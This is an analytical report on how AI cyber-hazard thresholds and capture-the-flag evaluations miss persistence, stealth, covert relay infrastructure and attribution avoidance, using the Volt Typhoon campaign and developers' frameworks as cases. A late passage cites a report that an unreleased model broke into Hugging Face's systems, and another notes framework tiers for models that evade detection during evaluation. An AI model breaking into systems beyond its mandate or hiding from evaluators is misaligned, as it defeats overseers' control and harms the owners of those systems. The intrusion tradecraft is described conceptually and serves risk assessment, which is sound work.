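# Persistence, covert infrastructure and attribution avoidance in definitions of AI cyber hazard

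## What does a real intrusion need besides breaking in?

A computer intrusion is the unauthorised use of someone else's computer or network. Some intrusions last only minutes, while others are part of an intrusion campaign, a sustained operation against one or more networks that runs from the first preparations through the final effect and its aftermath. States run campaigns to spy or prepare sabotage, and criminals run them for money. AI models can now do much of the technical work, so several AI developers have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Developers judge how close a model is to a threshold partly by testing it on short hacking puzzles.

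The usual puzzle is a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, in which the author hides a string of text, the flag, for the solver to find. In an easy, invented example, the solver opens a file that contains only the line IODJ{EUHDG}, guesses that the author moved every letter three places forward in the alphabet, moves them back and reads FLAG{BREAD}. In harder tasks, the flag is on a practice server, and the solver has to find and use a software flaw to reach it. Either way, the task ends when the solver submits the flag.

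In a campaign, the equivalent moment comes about halfway through. The intruder has a foothold, meaning initial access to a computer or network, and now has to keep it, use it remotely, avoid detection and avoid leaving evidence that could identify them. Tradecraft, a word borrowed from spying, covers these skills.

### The stages of a campaign

The best-known map of an intrusion came from three analysts at the American defence company Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2020), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a paper that first appeared in 2011, took over the military idea of a "kill chain", a sequence of steps in which one failure interrupts the whole. Their chain has seven stages:

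1. Reconnaissance: the intruder chooses targets and studies them.
2. Weaponization: the intruder packages an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) with a program for remote access.
3. Delivery: the intruder gets the package to the target, by email for instance.
4. Exploitation: the intruder's code runs on the victim's machine.
5. Installation: the intruder plants a program that keeps the way in open.
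6. Command and control: the victim's machine makes contact with a server that the intruder runs, and the intruder can now work inside the network by hand.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what the operation was for, such as copying data, damaging it or moving on to other machines.

A CTF task mostly exercises stage four, exploitation. Hutchins and colleagues cared about the other six because, if every stage has to work, a defender needs to stop only one. An intruder who repeats anything makes that easier. They were impatient with the security industry's fixation on zero-day exploits, which use undisclosed flaws. They argued that such an exploit is wasted if the intruder sends it from a server the defenders already recognise.

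Their illustration follows one group through three attempts over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and discovered a zero-day exploit in the process. In March the group sent the same exploit in new packaging through new infrastructure. It got past the defences that had caught it before, but a later defence stopped the attempt. By June the defenders had protections in place from weaponization through to command and control. Since the exploit didn't change between December and March, any progress the group made came from changing the packaging and infrastructure.

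The chain is less suited to describing long campaigns because it runs in a line and then stops. ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE, sets no fixed order. It sorts attacker behaviour from real incidents into tactics (what the attacker wants to achieve) and techniques (the means). An intruder can pursue several tactics at once, or return to the same one for years. Version 20, dated 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

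Persistence and command and control each have their own tactic in MITRE ATT&CK. Evasion did too, under the name Defense Evasion, until MITRE announced in the April 2026 edition of its *Updates* that it was splitting the tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* describes Stealth as avoiding detection and Defense Impairment as disabling or breaking defences. The difference matters to an intruder who hopes to stay for years, because a security product that suddenly stops reporting may itself attract attention.

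No ATT&CK tactic has avoiding attribution as its goal. In *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from nine other countries classify Chinese hackers' use of hidden relay networks partly under Resource Development, the tactic for acquiring what an operation needs, and partly under Command and Control. Anyone who uses ATT&CK as a checklist of dangerous skills could therefore tick every tactic without considering whether the attacker stays anonymous.

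### Volt Typhoon

A group called Volt Typhoon used these skills for years in a campaign that governments have described in unusual detail. Microsoft uncovered the campaign and, in *Volt Typhoon targets US critical infrastructure with living-off-the-land techniques*, reported stealthy activity inside American infrastructure organisations, which it attributed to a state-sponsored group based in China. The cyber security agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued a joint advisory at the same time, on 24 May 2023 (Lostri, 2023).

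The fullest official account, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, followed nine months later. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and partners from the same five countries, and the NSA (2024) announced it on 7 February 2024. By then the American agencies had worked inside the networks of victims, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, and had seen indications that the group had kept access to some of those networks for "at least five years".

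The agencies' figure of five years, counted back from February 2024, dates the group's access to early 2019. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), a case summary for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, dates its access to infrastructure organisations only from mid-2021. The agencies' figure is better founded because it comes from incident response at the victims, but they wrote of "indications" and of "some" victims, so it does not show that five years was the typical stay.

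In May 2023 Microsoft had moderate confidence that the group was building the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. By February 2024 the American agencies had high confidence that it was pre-positioning, which means securing access in advance for later sabotage. They inferred this from its behaviour. Its choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage, and once inside, it did very little except explore and renew its access. Industry investigators saw it take login details but no other data. In one confirmed case it had reached a control system, a computer that runs physical equipment, and could have reached a second.

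Volt Typhoon relayed its traffic through hundreds of hijacked home and small-office routers in the United States to conceal that the hacking came from China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. Researchers at the telecoms company Lumen Technologies had publicly tied this network, called the KV Botnet, to the group less than two months before the department's announcement, according to SecurityWeek's *US Gov Disrupts SOHO Router Botnet Used by Chinese APT Volt Typhoon*. The FBI removed the malware with a court's permission in December 2023, and the department made the operation public on 31 January 2024. The department warned that restarting a router without taking further steps would undo the protection and leave the router open to reinfection.

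Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, reported in October 2026 that Volt Typhoon carried on after the FBI's takedown and relied more heavily on a second system of relays. Lumen's researchers call this system Silent Train and trace it back to late 2023, so it existed at about the time the FBI acted. The researchers have notified hundreds of victims.

China rejects the attribution. It had long denied such accusations, but since 2023 it has also published its own reports about who Volt Typhoon is. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, describes these reports as disinformation in its study *China's Expanding Cyber Playbook*.

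### What kept the campaign going

Persistence means keeping access after restarts, password changes and attempts at removal. Without it, an intruder can lose access in a routine reboot and have to break in again, which gives defenders another chance to notice. Volt Typhoon relied mainly on stolen login details for genuine user accounts. These go out of date, so the group had to keep stealing new ones. According to CISA and its partners, it probably copied one victim organisation's store of login details from three servers over four years. At another victim, it did so twice in nine months.

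Command and control (C2) is the channel through which an intruder directs compromised machines. Without it, an intruder who has gained a foothold can neither send instructions nor get anything back. The channel also puts the intruder at risk of detection, because for as long as the operation needs steering, its traffic has to cross the edge of the victim's network, where defenders can watch for it. Hutchins and colleagues noted that the intrusions they studied depended heavily on manual work, which requires more C2 traffic than a program acting alone would need.

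Covert infrastructure is the servers, accounts and relays that carry an operation while hiding who runs it. An intruder who connected directly from their own office would give defenders an address to block and investigators a place to start. The NCSC and its partners describe networks of hijacked devices as a "low-cost, low-risk, deniable" way to work. They have seen intruders use these networks at every stage of the chain, from scouting a target to extracting stolen data, so covert infrastructure doesn't belong to any single one of the seven stages.

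Covert relay networks also weaken the defence that Hutchins and colleagues proposed. They reasoned that intruders must reuse tools and infrastructure because anything else would cost too much, and that defenders can exploit each reuse. That assumption looks much weaker now. In the NCSC's account, several groups may share one network of relays, and the devices in it keep changing, so fixed lists of bad addresses lose much of their value. Lumen's researchers watched Volt Typhoon go further, building a new chain of relays in under two minutes and using it for sessions that averaged about four hours. Michael Horka, who led the research, told Kapko that the effort went "purely to making important operations difficult to discover and trace".

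A campaign needs covert infrastructure, but the people who break in may get it from somebody else. The NCSC and its partners cite evidence that Chinese information security companies build and run such networks. One company, Integrity Technology Group, managed a network that infected more than 200,000 devices worldwide in 2024. The availability of outside suppliers affects how useful an AI model's help with covert infrastructure would be.

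Operational security means keeping an operation and its operators from being discovered, during the operation and afterwards. It includes evasion, which means avoiding detection by security products and staff. Volt Typhoon studied its victims' staff and defences before entering, adapted to each network, and mostly used software that was already there, so that its activity resembled ordinary administration. This slowed the operation, because an intruder who must look ordinary cannot do much at once.

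When operational security fails in one intrusion, it usually puts others at risk, because investigators can look for the same traces elsewhere. After the May 2023 disclosure of Volt Typhoon, for example, American agencies established that the activity belonged to a broader campaign against infrastructure across the United States and its territories.

Attribution means investigators working out who carried out an intrusion and stating how confident they are. *Here to stay*, a MERICS study of Chinese state-affiliated hacking, explains that relays make this hard because investigators can often identify only the last "hop", the final machine before the target. In Volt Typhoon's case, that machine might be an American family's router. The NCSC says some ordinary customers use the same relay networks to browse the internet, and where they do, even a correctly identified relay proves little about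 who was using it.

It is less obvious what an intruder loses by being named. *The Attribution Dividend* (2024), from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), starts from the position that law and norms have not stopped state hackers and that sanctions are largely exhausted, and suggests making their operations more troublesome and expensive instead. The Volt Typhoon case fits that modest expectation fairly well. Because it was exposed, the group lost a relay network and defenders in several countries started looking for it, but the campaign continued. A criminal within reach of the police has more to fear from a correct attribution than an officer of a foreign state does.

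### Long and quick operations

How much of this an intruder needs depends on the purpose. Pre-positioning for sabotage needs the most, because the intruder does not choose the date. The access must still work when a crisis comes, and discovery the week before would waste years of upkeep. Espionage also benefits from every extra month, but a spy collects information along the way and so keeps part of the value if defenders find the intrusion. However, carrying data out adds a risk of detection, because it creates traffic that defenders can see.

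A thief who wants one database can leave before anyone looks. Extortionists have to reveal the intrusion to demand payment, as ransomware gangs do after locking a victim's files. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), an overview of a year's investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports that criminal groups seek immediate impact while espionage groups seek extreme persistence. Some criminal groups also break in and then hand over access to another group. The median time between entry and hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

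Extortionists can stop hiding the intrusion once they send their demand, but they still need covert infrastructure and anonymity long afterwards, while they negotiate and collect payment. Avoiding detection is a separate problem from avoiding identification, and attackers running a quick operation can tolerate being detected far more easily than being identified.

Investigators measure the first with dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery. The latest figures are in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers the firm's investigations of targeted attacks during 2025:

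| Cases investigated in 2025 | Dwell time |
|---|---|
| All cases | median 14 days (11 in 2024) |
| Espionage | median 122 days |
| North Korean IT workers | median 122 days |
| Cases involving the BRICKSTORM backdoor | average 393 days |

In the North Korean cases, people take remote jobs under false identities. BRICKSTORM is a particularly stealthy backdoor, a program that gives an intruder a lasting way in. The BRICKSTORM figure is an average, which a few very long cases can raise, so it is not directly comparable with the medians.

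The two-week median in the first row greatly understates how long espionage intrusions go undetected, partly because a median doesn't reflect how long the longest intrusions last. Take nine invented intrusions with dwell times of 2, 3, 5, 9, 14, 20, 30, 122 and 393 days. The median is the middle value, 14. If the last two intruders had each stayed for five years, the median would still be 14, but the average would have risen from 66 days to 415. Espionage accounts for a minority of intrusions, so its long dwell times have little effect on the overall median. Of the clusters of attacker activity that Mandiant observed in 2025, 41% were after money and 16% were engaged in espionage. The espionage share had doubled from 8% the year before, and the overall median rose by three days.

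Quick crime also shortens the figure for reasons that have little to do with the defenders' skill. In 14% of all Mandiant's cases, and in 44% of those involving ransomware, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker. The measured time ended in those cases because the attacker chose to reveal the intrusion, which a spy will not do.

Both medians exclude undiscovered intrusions. Long, careful campaigns are the most likely to go undiscovered, so 122 days may well understate how long spies stay. Late discovery also harms the investigation. Organisations commonly keep network logs for 90 days, but the median espionage case went unnoticed for 122. In at least half of these cases, logs kept for 90 days would no longer show how the intruder got in.

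## What do current hazard definitions say about these skills?

Developers and lawmakers use hazard definitions to specify which AI cyber capabilities count as dangerous. Few of the main definitions mention how long an intruder keeps access, and none mentions avoiding attribution. Stealth appears a little more often, usually as a single adjective or in a list of examples.

A definition can cover a skill without mentioning it. An "end-to-end" attack might include months of undisturbed access, or it might stop once the intruder controls the network, and developers rarely specify which they mean. Each definition therefore needs two separate checks, one for whether it mentions a skill and one for whether its broadest reasonable reading includes that skill.

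### Company thresholds

The most useful comparison is a table in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (13 February 2026). The Forum is a non-profit that leading AI developers support, and the table gives six members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. These six are half of the twelve developers that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists as having published safety policies.

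Most of these thresholds depend on uplift, meaning how much an AI model adds to what a person or group could do without it. The Forum found that they usually concern significant uplift to people with little hacking skill, or a model's ability to carry out a whole attack without human help. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker.

Amazon's threshold is the narrowest. A model reaches it by enabling a moderately skilled person to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate the exploits for them. A model that could maintain a spy's access to a power company's network for five years would fall outside this wording if someone else had to gain that access first.

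Meta's three thresholds cover the automated end-to-end compromise of a well-protected corporate network, the automated exploitation of zero-days before defenders can patch them, and widespread economic damage from scams. The network threshold does not clearly require evasion, because Meta's two examples of good protection, up-to-date software and multi-factor login, keep intruders out but do little to reveal one who is already inside.

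Microsoft's High level covers uplift to people of low to medium skill who want to carry out highly disruptive attacks. Its examples end with "complex malware or other tactics, techniques, and procedures". Security specialists use "tactics, techniques, and procedures" for almost everything an attacker does, so the phrase could cover all of tradecraft, but it would give a tester no particular reason to examine any one skill.

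Google DeepMind's wording is the most open-ended. It refers to uplift that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale", meaning harm weighted by its likelihood. Suppose a group has footholds in 20 infrastructure networks and loses 10% of them each month to restarts, password changes and clean-ups. After a year it has about 6 left. If an AI model's help cut the monthly loss to 5%, the group would have about 11 left and could do nearly twice as much damage in a crisis without any new exploits. DeepMind's wording could capture that change, but Amazon's could not. However, applying DeepMind's wording requires an estimate of the harm, and the Forum considers future risk hard to estimate reliably.

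Only Anthropic's entry in the Forum's table mentions stealth. It covers the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, and one of its examples is "orchestrating extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions". "Extensive" suggests breadth more than duration, and "destructive" arguably excludes espionage.

The Forum took this wording from version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic replaced it with a substantially changed version 3.0 eleven days after the Forum's report, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, sets out four thresholds, none of which is about cyber attacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one automated research.

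Anthropic still assesses cyber risk, but in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with Californian law. The framework includes cyber offence among the risks it sorts into tiers. The company also classifies individual requests. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model sort cyber activity into four groups, from prohibited to benign, and respond differently to each.

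### OpenAI's three descriptions

Between April 2025 and May 2026 OpenAI described dangerous cyber capability in three documents, giving stealth more room each time. The first, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is the one it uses to classify its models. It has two levels, each with two alternative conditions:

- **High:** the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in real operations.
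- **Critical:** the model can find and build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or can devise and carry out new end-to-end attack strategies against such targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it requires them during development too.

OpenAI's definitions of High and Critical cyber capability don't mention duration, stealth, infrastructure or attribution. OpenAI does mention "novel methods of command-and-control" in a note on the risks of Critical models, as an example of the operations it considers most dangerous because they are unpredictable and scarce. This emphasis on novelty fits long campaigns poorly. Volt Typhoon, for example, kept its access for years mainly with stolen login details and software its victims already had.

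The High threshold does not require novelty, but it may require automation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, objects that AI could make human attackers much more capable before it automates their work. The objection has some merit, although the words "including by" in the definition allow for other ways to remove a bottleneck. If a group is limited by how many staff it has to maintain its relays, a model that helps with that work could arguably qualify as High.

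OpenAI moved towards this broader reading in December 2025. Its blog post *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) classes a model as High if it can build zero-day exploits that work remotely on strongly defended systems, or if it can "meaningfully assist" with complex, "stealthy" intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Assistance is now enough to qualify, and the description includes stealth. However, the post explains the framework, whose own wording did not change.

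The third description is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which has three tiers. Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the High and Critical conditions, but OpenAI adds examples to every tier, and these come closer to tradecraft than any other company wording here:

- **Tier 1** includes "operational security guidance extending campaign longevity".
- **Tier 2** includes "long-running stealthy or short-running aggressive" campaigns, and consistency in operations "to scale damage or avoid discovery".
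- **Tier 3** includes adapting to strong defences and sustaining whole operations without human intervention.

OpenAI recognises advice on staying hidden as a form of cyber assistance, but puts it in the lowest tier, alongside help that anyone could get from public sources. It puts carrying out a long, quiet campaign one tier higher. That tier does not require stealth, because its examples also fit a model that runs short, noisy campaigns and scales up the damage. The definitions do not mention covert infrastructure or attribution, though "operational security" could include both.

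OpenAI is much more explicit about concealment when the model itself is hiding. In the same framework's loss-of-control tiers, a Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, and a Tier 3 model avoids detection while carrying out detailed plans. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems similarly includes a capacity for "subterfuge". Both companies evidently regard concealment as dangerous in a model that might deceive its developer, but they have written less about a model that helps a user hide from a victim.

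OpenAI says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach. The newer document, which applies parts of the framework to legal obligations, was written for regulators and has the more detailed wording.

### Public rules

OpenAI's governance framework also serves as its public summary under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. In the framework, OpenAI describes cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by making attacks easier for newcomers or increasing their impact. The examples are "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use, and attack scaling". Only "operational use" clearly covers more than finding and exploiting flaws. The term could include everything an intruder does after entry, but it doesn't specify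 any of those activities for an assessor to examine.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic praised the law for giving developers flexibility in how they do this. OpenAI's framework, written partly to comply with the law, covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

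A measure based on harm can cover any skill that leads to enough harm. Sabotage of a power grid could meet the threshold, and the years of hidden access beforehand would count as part of the model's contribution. Espionage fits less well, because a government that reads another's messages for five years may do serious harm without causing any single incident whose cost an assessor could estimate.

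GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This reliance on companies is a weakness where a law lets them set the detailed tiers, because a developer can disclose its tiers in full without having a threshold for persistence.

### The wordings compared

The table below separates what each definition explicitly mentions from what it could cover on the widest fair reading. The entries for Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and the first Anthropic entry, use the January 2026 wording collected by the Frontier Model Forum.

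| Definition | Duration of access | Stealth | Covert infrastructure | Attribution | Widest fair reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No | No | No | No | Finding and exploiting flaws only |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | No | "hard-to-detect" | No | No | Persistence, as part of an extensive intrusion |
| Anthropic, four thresholds in version 3.4 | No | No, for cyber | No | No | No cyber threshold among the four |
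| Google DeepMind | No | No | No | No | Any skill that adds enough expected harm |
| Meta | No | No | No | No | Evasion, as part of an end-to-end compromise |
| Microsoft | No | No | No | No | Any skill, under "tactics, techniques, and procedures" |
| OpenAI, High and Critical | No | No | C2 only, in a note on risk | No | Any skill that is a bottleneck or part of an end-to-end attack |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | No | "stealthy" | No | No | Any skill that a complex intrusion needs |
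| OpenAI, May 2026 tiers | "long-running", "longevity" | "stealthy", "avoid discovery" | No | No | The other two, under "operational security" |
| EU cyber offence risk, in OpenAI's summary | No | No | No | No | Any skill, under "operational use" |
| California's catastrophic risk, in OpenAI's framework | No | No | No | No | Any skill that contributes to a large enough incident |

The Forum advises developers to model threats with the kill chain and ATT&CK, both of which include command and control, and notes that a critical bottleneck may occur at any stage. But its list of five abilities that would strongly suggest a model has reached a threshold leaves out keeping access and running hidden infrastructure. The five are planning attacks, discovering zero-days, developing complex malware, escalating privileges, and attacking a well-protected target autonomously. A test of the last ability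 might exercise the two missing skills, but only if it ran long enough for them to matter.

### How OpenAI classified Astra

The first model to reach OpenAI's Critical level shows how much the either-or structure of these definitions matters. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. It based this on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments, but published no scores and described the results only as significant advances in cybersecurity and agentic coding (coding by software that takes actions on its own).

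Failing to rule out a capability is a weaker result than finding it, but OpenAI still tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. This fits its stated practice of sometimes treating a model as over a threshold when the company cannot show that the model is below it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) settled the matter on 1 September: Astra met the Critical threshold. This time the company gave specific evidence:

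- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known vulnerabilities.
- OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen material from that test in training, so it built a second one from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days along the way.
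- In assessments led by experts, it built a chain of exploits that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.
- It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later and confirmed the Critical level in its *Safety overview* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

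This is strong evidence that Astra meets the exploit condition of Critical, and meeting one condition is enough. None of the results in the 1 September announcement measures how long Astra can keep access, whether defenders would notice it or whether investigators could trace its operator, and OpenAI did not need to know these things to reach its decision. The Critical label is therefore little guide to how well Astra could run a covert campaign, which would need separate tests.

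The wording of the definitions also influences the safeguards. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must stop malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems, or from carrying out end-to-end attacks on well-protected targets. These two requirements closely match the two Critical conditions. Helping someone keep access to an already compromised network could fall outside both, but Astra may still refuse because OpenAI trains it to refuse a broader set of harmful cyber requests.

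The definition may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, partly because another unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, described plans to bring the company's monitoring, alignment and security safeguards together and to better reflect the capabilities of future models, but did not propose new wording for the cyber levels. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its new training practices as still in progress.

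### The missing expert attacker

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that company frameworks generally do not address how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use AI, even though these groups may be able to do the most harm. It suggests that they may get less immediate value from AI and be more attentive to international norms. The second suggestion is doubtful for state hackers, who matter most here. SWP's study of attribution started from the position that law and norms had not stopped them.

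Microsoft's definition is a partial exception. One of its two Critical conditions is a model that enables "a well-resourced and expert actor" to develop and carry out new, effective strategies against well-protected targets. But this condition again requires novelty, and an expert group might want AI mainly to do familiar work more cheaply.

Leaving these groups out affects tradecraft more than exploitation. Lasting, hidden access is mostly useful to states, so a definition built around novices will tend to overlook the users who would benefit most from help with it.

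A reasonable argument for the omission is that states already have these skills, as Volt Typhoon demonstrated, so a model that only matches their staff gives them little new ability. OpenAI uses similar reasoning to choose which broad areas of risk to track. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires the harmful outcome to be "net new", meaning people could not achieve it with the tools of about 2021. Long-term hidden access by a state would fail that test.

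However, OpenAI's criterion also accounts for scale and cost. Suppose an intelligence service has enough operators to maintain two long campaigns, and AI lets the same people maintain ten. Eight more sets of victims then have an intruder in their networks, even though no novice has gained a skill and nobody has discovered a zero-day.

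## What does a capture-the-flag score leave out?

A capture-the-flag (CTF) score doesn't measure whether a model can stay in a system for months, work quietly or remain anonymous, because none of these abilities helps it find a flag. Most of this gap comes from the format, and evaluators have known about it for some time.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a recent example of CTF testing. The company tested Beam, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, on 50 private CTF tasks built by Irregular, a security evaluation firm. Forty tasks examine single skills, and ten are longer scenarios that include some work after gaining entry. For each task, the model had a fresh, isolated machine with standard security tools and could issue up to 1,000 commands.

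### What the rules remove

A capture-the-flag task ends when the intruder finds the flag, and nobody restarts the machine or changes a password before then, so persistence earns no points. An intruder who would lose access at the next reboot gets the same point as one who would still have access a year later. Reflection AI acknowledges that its set of tasks "does not exercise persistence".

CTF tasks are also short, usually hours at most, and Beam's limit counted commands instead of time. An intruder who spread 1,000 commands over five years would run about one every two days. That would count the same under the limit as 1,000 commands in an afternoon, although the slow intruder has to keep up with a changing network, as Volt Typhoon did with its stolen login details.

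Most capture-the-flag tasks have no defender who reacts, so a model has little need to avoid detection. Suppose one model tries 900 wrong passwords before it finds the flag, and another logs in at the first attempt. Both score one point, but the first would have set off alarms at many companies. *StealthBench* (2026) also criticizes existing benchmarks in general for measuring what an AI agent achieves but not how it does so.

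Some CTF tasks include a detector, and Beam's set had some evasion scenarios. But a detector with fixed rules is easier to evade than a security team, which can notice something odd, investigate and change its defences. Even *CyberPersistBench* (2026), a newer test built around persistence, has no defenders who adapt.

The organisers also supply all the infrastructure. Beam's targets were either on the model's own machine or on an internal network with no route to the internet. The model never needed its own server, account or relay, and the test provided the channel that carried its commands.

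Infrastructure can matter more than the skill researchers test. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) gives phishing as an example. Many researchers had studied how well AI models write phishing emails, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. The Anti-Phishing Working Group saw phishing rise steadily until March 2023 and then drop suddenly, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a source of free domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what held phishers back, though they accept that slow adoption of AI could also explain the figures.

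In a CTF task, the organisers already know who the player is, and no one investigates what the player left behind. Because each task starts afresh, a player can use the same tools every time without the risk that Hutchins and colleagues saw in repetition.

Reflection AI considers a strong CTF result necessary but not sufficient as evidence that a model would help real attackers. Such a result is clearly not sufficient, but it may not be necessary either. A group that already has footholds could benefit from help keeping them, even from a model that can't solve a single hard exploitation task. The company evidently sees some danger in such help, since it removed "operational tradecraft" from Beam's training data. Its 50 tasks do little to measure how much tradecraft the model knows despite that removal.

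### Skills that evaluators had already named

Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, which dates from 2024 and reached version 1.1 in April 2025, is a taxonomy of the skills that the firm thinks evaluators should test. It has five main headings: reconnaissance, building tools and malware, using tools, operational security, and "infection vectors", or ways in. The operational security heading covers staying hidden both during an operation and afterwards, and has three parts:

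- avoiding discovery, which means reaching a goal without alerting security products or staff
- adapting to the target, which includes planning how to stay in a particular network for a long time
- evading forensics and attribution, which means that after discovery, investigators have little to work with, the loss of one tool doesn't expose the whole operation, and it remains unclear who was responsible

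None of the hazard definitions compared earlier has an equivalent of the third part.

Irregular puts infrastructure under building tools and malware. It mentions persistence in several places, including as a goal of using software already on the victim's machine and as a setting in which an intruder might use other skills. An evaluator who wrote one task for each main heading could easily miss both.

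The taxonomy also leaves out planning and orchestration, because they aren't unique to cybersecurity, and purchases on criminal markets, because Irregular expects other kinds of evaluation to cover them. Both exclusions keep the list manageable, but a campaign that lasts for years needs a lot of planning, and some intruders get their relay networks from outside suppliers.

MITRE began work on its own framework in spring 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*. The framework, set out in *OCCULT* by Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025), is more a method than a list of skills. They want security experts to build repeatable tests around real attackers' tactics, replacing the "all-or-nothing" results of CTF tasks. They start from the premise, quoted in SC Media's *Researchers pitch OCCULT for managing AI security threats*, that large offensive operations have usually needed highly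 educated operators, teams with several specialisms and a wealthy sponsor. A model that replaces part of such a team could matter even if it can't do everything alone.

They tested the method with three benchmarks. On multiple-choice questions about offensive operations, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 answered more than 90% correctly. In other tests, Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral models did markedly better than earlier models when acting as attackers in CyberLayer, MITRE's simulator of attack and defence.

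Irregular chose not to rely on evidence like the multiple-choice result because its taxonomy is meant to measure practical skill, not knowledge. The difference between the two is especially large for stealth. A model may know a great deal about how intruders avoid detection and still be detected when it has to act. The CyberLayer tests come closer to practice, but they show improvement in attacking generally, not specifically in staying hidden.

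### Google DeepMind's 2025 framework

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to cover the whole attack chain in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They started from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. They combined these with expert advice and public records of major incidents to choose seven representative types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks.

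For each type, they looked for bottlenecks, meaning stages that take attackers a lot of time, labour or expertise or that are hard to repeat against many targets. They argue that AI is most dangerous when it makes one of these stages easy, because the difficulty has kept less capable attackers out. Suppose finding a new flaw takes six months and the rest of an attack takes six weeks. A model that halves the search saves three months, which is more than the six weeks saved by a model that does all the remaining work.

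The appendix lists tradecraft among the bottlenecks. For malware attacks, this includes evading detection, keeping access and maintaining a covert C2 channel. For denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a service with traffic, it includes hiding where the attack comes from.

The researchers then worked with outside organisations to create 50 new tasks, which they kept private so that models couldn't have seen the answers in training. They tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on these tasks, using a scaffold that let it issue up to 30 commands per attempt. It solved 11 of the 50 according to the final version of the paper, or 12 according to an earlier version. The researchers judged that the model couldn't carry out a whole attack or help significantly with a high-impact one.

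They also reported results for four groups of skills, which closely resemble Irregular's headings. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives the number of tasks in each group, but the percentages allow a fairly confident reconstruction. A rate of 11.11% means one task in nine, or two in 18, and so on, while 6.25% means one in 16 or a multiple of that. If each task belongs to only one group, just one combination adds up to 50 tasks with 11 solved:

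| Skill group | Reported success | Tasks (inferred) | Solved (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational security | 40% | 15 | 6 |
| Malware development | 30% | 10 | 3 |
| Reconnaissance | 11.11% | 9 | 1 |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 16 | 1 |
| Total | | 50 | 11 |

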